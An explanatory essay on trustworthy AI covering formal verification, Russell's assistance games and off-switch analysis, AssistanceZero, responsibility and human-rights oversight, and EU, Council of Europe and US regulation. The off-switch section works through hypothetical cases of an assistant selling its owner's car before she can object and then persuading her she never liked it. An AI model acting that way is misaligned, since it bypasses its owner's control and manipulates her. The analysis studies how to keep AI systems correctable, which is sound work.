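This does not help anyone decide what to prove. Mathematicians usually agree on a statement before they look for a proof, but for an aircraft, somebody first has to turn "take all possible measures" to avoid a collision into a formula. A quick proof of the wrong formula could do harm by making people overconfident. An AI system could suggest a formula, but people would still have to judge whether it matched what they meant. For a system that works from camera images, nobody can define "pedestrian" exactly in terms of pixels. Fisher's beneficiality is even harder to define, because it covers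 everything people would like the system to do.

### Russell's alternative to fixed objectives

Russell thinks people should stop trying to write down the whole objective. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people supply an objective and the machine optimises it. A route planner minimises cost, a game program maximises its chance of winning, and a learning program minimises its errors. This causes trouble when the objective is wrong or incomplete. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food and family turned to gold too. A more capable machine makes the mistake worse, because it is better at pursuing the wrong objective.

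Companies may struggle to correct an objective even after they see the harm it causes. Russell gives the example of social media companies, which he says realised fairly soon what maximising clicks was doing, yet fixing it has still proved very difficult.

He proposes three principles instead:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are.
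3. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

An assistance game puts these principles into mathematics. It has two players, a human H and a robot R, who share a payoff function θ. H knows θ, while R has only a prior P(θ), which assigns a probability to each thing that H might want. When H takes an action a, R can revise its estimate by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) × P(θ)

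The term P(a | θ) is R's model of how a person with preferences θ would behave. For example, if R sees H carry an umbrella to the door, it should raise the probability it assigns to her wanting to stay dry. R's conclusion can be wrong if it starts from a bad prior or if its model of how people act on their preferences is inaccurate.

### The off-switch game

Russell says that a robot in such a game will, under reasonable assumptions, ask permission before risky actions and allow people to switch it off. He and three colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, worked out why in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016).

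Suppose an assistant program could sell its owner's old car to someone who has made an offer. She knows how much the car means to her, but the assistant does not. It thinks that the sale's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. It has three options:

- It can sell the car at once. The average of −40 and 60 is 10, so this is worth 10.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
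- It can tell her its plan and wait. If she is rational, she lets the sale go ahead when its value is positive and switches the assistant off when it is negative. The value is positive 60% of the time and then averages 30, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

The assistant does better by waiting because she can prevent a bad sale. There is a 40% chance of such a sale, which would cost her 20 on average, so waiting gains 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better whenever, given the robot's information, the action could turn out either well or badly.

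But people are not always rational. If the owner picks the wrong option a fraction e of the time, whatever the stakes, waiting is worth 18(1 − e) − 8e = 18 − 26e. If she is wrong more than about 31% of the time, this falls below 10, and the assistant does better to sell without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. That is sensible for a toddler, but it means that the machine judges whether a person is competent to stop it, and it might misjudge an adult.

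A wrong prior can be worse. Suppose the assistant is sure the sale is worth between 5 and 60, when it would actually leave the owner 30 worse off. The assistant expects to gain 32.5 by selling at once. If it thinks she makes a mistake one time in ten, it expects only 29.25 from waiting, so it sells the car before she can object.

The obvious reply, making the machine less sure of itself, can also make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this happens when a robot is more uncertain than the evidence warrants, especially if it has many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a need for "a fine balance". Learning also upsets the balance, because a robot that grows more certain has less reason to wait. This does no harm if the robot has learned correctly, but people most need the off switch when it has learned incorrectly.

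Preferences can also change. An assistant designed to keep its owner satisfied could sell the car and then persuade her that she had never liked it. Russell's basic model assumes that preferences are stable, and he calls their changeability perhaps the most important open question. Designers could make the machine serve only the preferences she had at the start, but then it might hold her to tastes she has outgrown for good reasons.

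### Assistance games in Minecraft

There was also a practical objection, because for years researchers could solve assistance games only when the human had very few possible goals. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, again including Russell, raised the number from fewer than 20 in earlier work to more than 10<sup>400</sup>. Their assistant helps a player build a house in a version of Minecraft. The player knows what the house should look like, and the assistant has to work it out from what the player does. Together they gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each wrong one.

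A standard learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the player's actions and the points each move would earn, and had the assistant use these predictions to plan ahead. The number of blocks a simulated player had to place or break fell from about 200 to 158, and the finished share of the house rose from 71% to 80%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions, and rated the assistant nearly as helpful as a human expert. In one case the assistant built the walls too high, and after the player broke a single extra block, it removed the rest.

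This is good evidence that a machine can be useful while unsure of its aim. But it leaves the objections to the off-switch game largely untested, because the player's goal stays fixed, a wrong block is easy to remove, and the houses in training came from the same collection as those in the tests, so the assistant's prior was about right. Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train chatbots in a similar way, but they would need an accurate model of how people express what they want in conversation, which is much harder to get than a model of how people stack blocks.

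### Do the two approaches fit together?

Fisher wants a machine's reasons written down so that engineers can check them before anyone uses the machine. Russell's machine learns its aim from people's behaviour, so its aim is still incomplete when engineers check it. Fisher would have to class it as an adaptive system, and for those he offers only testing and approximation. He would find the Minecraft assistant hard to verify because its estimate of what the player wants is inside a neural network.

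The off-switch theorem is, however, the kind of proof Fisher wants, because it proves what an agent will choose given its beliefs. Engineers could similarly check that a program asks its owner before acting whenever it believes that the action might harm her and that she is able to judge. But this check has the same weakness as the proof about the aircraft, because a program that wrongly believed the action was harmless would pass.

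Engineers could do better for some actions by adding a fixed rule, such as never selling the owner's property without her approval. Russell, however, wants the machine to defer because it is uncertain, not because it follows a scripted rule. A fixed rule also has a drawback: an owner who is wrong more than 31% of the time would be better off, on average, if the assistant sold the car without asking. But the rule protects her even when the assistant has a bad prior or a low estimate of her judgment, and Fisher's methods could prove that the program follows it. For actions that are hard to undo, this protection probably outweighs the drawback. Most of what people want from a machine is harder to put into a rule, so engineers would have to test how well the machine had learned people's preferences.

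## Who should answer for AI systems, and who should check them?

Proofs and tests can show how a system behaves, but not who is to blame when it does harm or who should judge the evidence. Dignum, Chatila and Yeung address these questions in their sections of the chapter.

### Why people must answer for machines

Dignum thinks that only people can take responsibility for an AI system, and she worries that talk of responsible machines would give them an excuse. People have to answer both for the system's decisions and for their own decision to use it. Suppose a hospital lets a program decide which emergency patients see a doctor first. If the program ranks a man with a heart attack last, the hospital has to answer for that ranking. It also has to justify letting a program rank patients, even when nothing goes wrong.

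Dignum doesn't explain how to divide the responsibility. The hospital may have bought the program from a company that trained it on another hospital's records, and a nurse may have followed the ranking because her manager told her to. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a machine learns, sometimes nobody controls its behaviour well enough to deserve the blame. Dignum could reply that somebody still chose to use a machine that nobody controlled. This reply seems right for the hospital's managers, but less so for the nurse.

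The hospital example also shows why Dignum wants transparency to depend on the setting. A patient may need to know only that a program ranked her and how to object, while an inspector needs the training data and the error rates. But a company that sets its own standard of transparency will probably choose a cheap one, so Dignum's approach works only if somebody outside the company makes the final decision.

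### Should machines take ethical decisions?

Chatila thinks people should not delegate to machines any decision that involves ethical deliberation and has critical consequences. He has in mind proposals to let self-driving cars and autonomous weapons make ethical choices. He argues that ethics rests on human dignity and on the capacity to deliberate and to act freely and intentionally. A computer only manipulates symbols, and it can choose only among possibilities that programmers have fixed, either directly or through training. He concludes that a machine cannot make an ethical decision, even if its actions have ethical consequences.

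This argument combines a claim about what machines can do with a claim about what people should let them do. The first claim is controversial. It resembles John Searle's 1980 argument that a computer manipulating symbols by rules understands nothing, which philosophers still dispute. The point about fixed possibilities looks weaker than it did in 2021, because a language model can now discuss a moral dilemma that nobody has written down before. This doesn't show that the model deliberates freely, but people's choices are also limited by their genes and upbringing, so limits alone don't distinguish machines from people.

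Chatila could rest his conclusion about delegation on Dignum's point about responsibility, without the disputed claim about ability. Courts do not let a wise passer-by sentence a burglar, even though she can deliberate well, because she has no authority to do it and nobody could hold her to account for a bad sentence. Both reasons would also apply to a machine that reasoned about ethics as well as any judge.

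In any case, the claim about ability would not be enough by itself. An airbag cannot deliberate, yet carmakers let it fire in a crash, knowing that it will occasionally injure someone. Chatila would presumably say that the engineers made the ethical decision when they designed the airbag. But then he should also accept a self-driving car that swerves according to a rule its engineers wrote. His principle excludes only a machine that weighs one life against another at the moment of the crash.

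Forbidding a system to use its own judgment does little harm in slow decisions such as sentencing, because a person can decide instead. But a self-driving car half a second from a crash cannot wait for a person to decide. If its judgment would save more lives than a rule written years earlier, forbidding it to use that judgment would lead to more deaths. Chatila does not discuss this.

### What should the checks be based on?

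Even if people keep the gravest decisions, other AI systems can still be unsafe. Chatila thinks companies will not reliably use good engineering methods unless a framework encourages or compels them to. He wants regulations to make technical standards, certification by independent and recognised bodies, and audits compulsory for AI, as they are in other industries. He also wants auditors to be able to examine a system's data and design process, and people harmed by the system to be able to get redress.

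Yeung agrees that outsiders should do the checking, but she asks what standard they should apply. Companies and governments have published many codes of AI ethics, most of which mention transparency, fairness and explainability. She finds these terms so vague that "AI ethics" is "an empty vessel" which anyone, including the large technology companies, can fill as they like. She proposes international human rights as the standard instead, for four reasons:

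1. Human rights are meant to apply everywhere. Charters differ between regions, but all of them rest on the equal worth of every person.
2. Constitutional democracies depend on them. AI systems increasingly affect who gets opportunities and resources, so a democracy has to protect people's rights against these systems too.
3. They come with a method for resolving conflicts. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may interfere with many of the rights only if the law provides for it, the purpose is on a short list, and the interference is necessary in a democratic society and proportionate.
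4. Courts and other institutions already apply them. Judges have built up a large body of rulings, and in many countries people can complain and have their rights enforced.

An ethics code can also be based on dignity and democracy, but it usually has no such method and no courts to enforce it. South Wales Police, for example, used cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and a Cardiff man, Ed Bridges, took them to court. The police could not have worked out what to do from a code that listed both privacy and public safety. In 2020 the Court of Appeal applied the Convention's conditions and identified what the police had to fix. It considered the interference with Bridges's privacy proportionate, but found it unlawful because the rules left officers too free to choose whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras.

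The case also shows why courts are not enough. The ruling came more than two years after the police had used the cameras near Bridges. Human rights treaties also mainly bind states. Bridges could rely on the Convention because the police are part of the state, but he would have had a weaker case against a supermarket with the same cameras.

Yeung therefore wants legislation. She argues that firms in a competitive market cannot be trusted to judge their own ethics. She wants an independent regulator with legal powers to investigate and punish, staffed by both technical and human rights experts, and she wants the public and the people affected to have a say. She developed the scheme with two colleagues, a computer scientist and a behavioural economist, in *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight* (Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna, 2019).

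She concedes that the scheme needs much more research. Human rights are abstract and their boundaries shift, so engineers can only partly build them into software. Human rights also don't cover everything people value. The social media algorithm that Russell describes might make public debate worse without violating any one person's rights. In *Beyond a Human Rights–Based Approach to AI Governance*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha considers and rejects the further objections that human rights are too Western and too individualistic. But the charge of individualism has some force in the social media case, because the harm is spread thinly over millions of people.

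### What the law requires in December 2026

Two legal instruments now cover much of what Yeung asked for. One is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski, 2026) explains that lawmakers modelled the Act on Europe's product safety rules. Yeung had also proposed adapting methods from safety engineering. The Act's strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which are certain AI systems in products such as medical devices, and many systems in eight areas listed in its Annex III, including hiring, education and policing. The Act distinguishes "providers", who develop a system and put it on the market, from "deployers", who use it in their work.

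The other instrument is a treaty on AI and human rights drawn up by the Council of Europe, a 46-country body separate from the EU.

| What Yeung asks for | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| Binding law | In force, but the main duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Will bind the states that ratify it, but is not yet in force |
| Design and deliberation | Providers must manage risks to rights when designing high-risk systems, but need not consult the people affected | States must take account of affected people's views "where appropriate" |
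| Assessment, testing and evaluation | Providers must test high-risk systems, and some deployers must assess the effects on rights | States must have measures for assessing risks to rights, but can choose who does it |
| Independent oversight, investigation and sanction | National authorities and the Commission's AI Office can demand documents and impose penalties | Each state must set up independent oversight, but no international court enforces the treaty |
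| Traceability, evidence and proof | Providers must keep technical documentation and build systems that record events | States must ensure that people can get enough information to contest decisions |

The Act departs furthest from Yeung's scheme on who checks a system before it goes on sale. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of high-risk systems in seven of the eight areas assess their own compliance, including companies that sell software for screening job applicants. Under the procedure, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its own quality management and examines its own documentation. In the eighth area, biometrics, which includes face recognition, a provider may need an approved outside body but can avoid one by fully applying official standards. High-risk products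 such as medical devices follow their existing product rules.

Regulators can check that work later. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives them full access to a high-risk system's training data and documentation, which could include formal proofs of the kind Fisher wants. They can see the source code only if they need it to judge compliance and other checks have failed or proved insufficient.

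Some deployers must also assess how a high-risk system will affect people's rights before they first use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, they must identify the groups affected, the specific risks of harm, the arrangements for human oversight and what they will do if harm occurs. The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses AI to choose staff is exempt. Deployers covered by the duty must send their results to the regulator but do not have to wait for approval.

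None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start for systems in the eight areas from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for those in products to 2 August 2028. The lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities, which are part of the framework Chatila had called for, were not ready. They also kept an exemption for older systems. A company that first sells a recruitment program in November 2027 can keep selling it to private employers for years without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

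Other parts of the Act already apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement for the bans, the transparency rules and the duties for general-purpose models. Another ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, took effect on 2 December.

The regulators required by the AI Act look much like the one Yeung described. The European Commission's *Article 70* requires national authorities to be independent and well resourced, with staff who understand fundamental rights as well as AI. Governments have been slow to appoint them. In spring 2026 the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* named a contact point for only eight of the 27 member states, although the deadline for appointing authorities had been August 2025.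 Ireland's was a government minister, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement of independence. Governments may have filled some of the gaps since.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose maker also built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. Its officials can enter a company's premises, copy records and order the company to explain its system. They can fine the company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses to cooperate. Despite these powers, the AI Office is not independent in the way Yeung wanted, because it belongs to the European Commission, which also promotes the use of AI.

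Before the delay, Smuha and Yeung (2025) argued in *The European Union's AI Act* that the Act hands critical regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight or redress, and that it "may deliver far less than it promises". A defender could reply that outside bodies lacked the capacity to examine every high-risk system, and that the Commission can extend outside assessment to more areas later. This is a fair reason for starting with self-assessment, but a weaker one for keeping it where a wrong decision can deprive someone of a job or a place at university.

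The Council of Europe's convention is further from having any effect. By October 2026, the Dutch government's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States and Japan, but only the EU had ratified the convention. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* explains that the treaty needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, and takes effect at least three months after the fifth. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards the three.

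States can also choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to them directly, while Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". The EU will apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act, so ratification probably adds little to what companies there already have to do.

### Voluntary audits in the United States

The White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September. The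 law firm Arnold & Porter discusses the accord in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

This provides the outside checker Yeung wants, which the EU does not require for most high-risk systems, and provides it much sooner. But no law backs the checker. In finance, companies also pay their own auditors, but the law requires the audit. After the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect and discipline auditors. An AI company that disliked its auditor's findings could end a voluntary arrangement, though this would do some harm to its reputation.

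### Is "trustworthy AI" the right aim?

Some critics object to trustworthy AI as an aim. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger belonged to the expert group whose definition the chapter adopts. In *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019), he called trustworthy AI a marketing story invented by industry. He had helped to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. He reported that the group removed the term under pressure from industry. He feared that companies were encouraging ethical debate to delay regulation. AI Myths' *Ethics guidelines will save us* describes this suspicion as part of a wider backlash in 2019.

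The best reply is that binding law did follow. The AI Act bans social scoring, one of Metzinger's red lines, and even he thought the guidelines were better than anything the United States or China had. But the Act does not cover military systems, and the main duties for high-risk systems will begin more than eight years after the guidelines appeared. The guidelines did not necessarily cause this delay.

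Other philosophers object that people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. Annette Baier illustrated the distinction in 1986 with the story of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had overslept, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed, because they relied on his habits without trusting him. Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) argues that AI systems have no motives and cannot be held responsible, so calling them trustworthy is a mistake that may draw attention away from the people in charge.

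Dignum can accept nearly all of this, since she wants people to trust the organisations and not the software. C. Thi Nguyen gives a different reply in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), where he argues that a climber trusts her rope in the sense that she stops asking whether it will hold. On that view machines can be trustworthy, but trusting them can also be dangerous, because a patient who stops questioning a diagnostic program will not notice when it is wrong.

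Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt make a more practical objection in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024). They argue that the EU treats an AI system as trustworthy once experts judge its risks acceptable, although people's trust also depends on how they see the institutions making that judgment. People may also disagree about which risks are acceptable. If a program that looks for benefit fraud wrongly accuses one claimant in a thousand, the ministry may accept that error rate, but claimants who could lose their income may not.

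A regulator could answer that a law cannot make people trust a system, but can only set conditions under which their trust would be justified, and that companies need to be able to tell whether they have met the threshold. This is a good answer if the people who bear the risk helped to set the threshold. Yeung's scheme would give them that role, but the Act does not even require deployers to consult these people when assessing how a system affects their rights.

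### The call for an international framework

In its joint conclusion, "Trustworthy AI" points out that a breakthrough in one country quickly becomes available everywhere. It therefore calls on all nations to concern themselves with trustworthy AI and to agree on an international governance framework based on research into technical robustness and safety.

The conclusion does not mention human rights. This may make agreement easier, since governments that disagree about free speech can still agree that a car's brakes should work. China has not signed the Council of Europe's convention, and Yeung's argument from democracy gives a government that rejects democracy no reason to sign. But a framework limited to robustness and safety would allow a face recognition system that reliably helped the police find dissidents.
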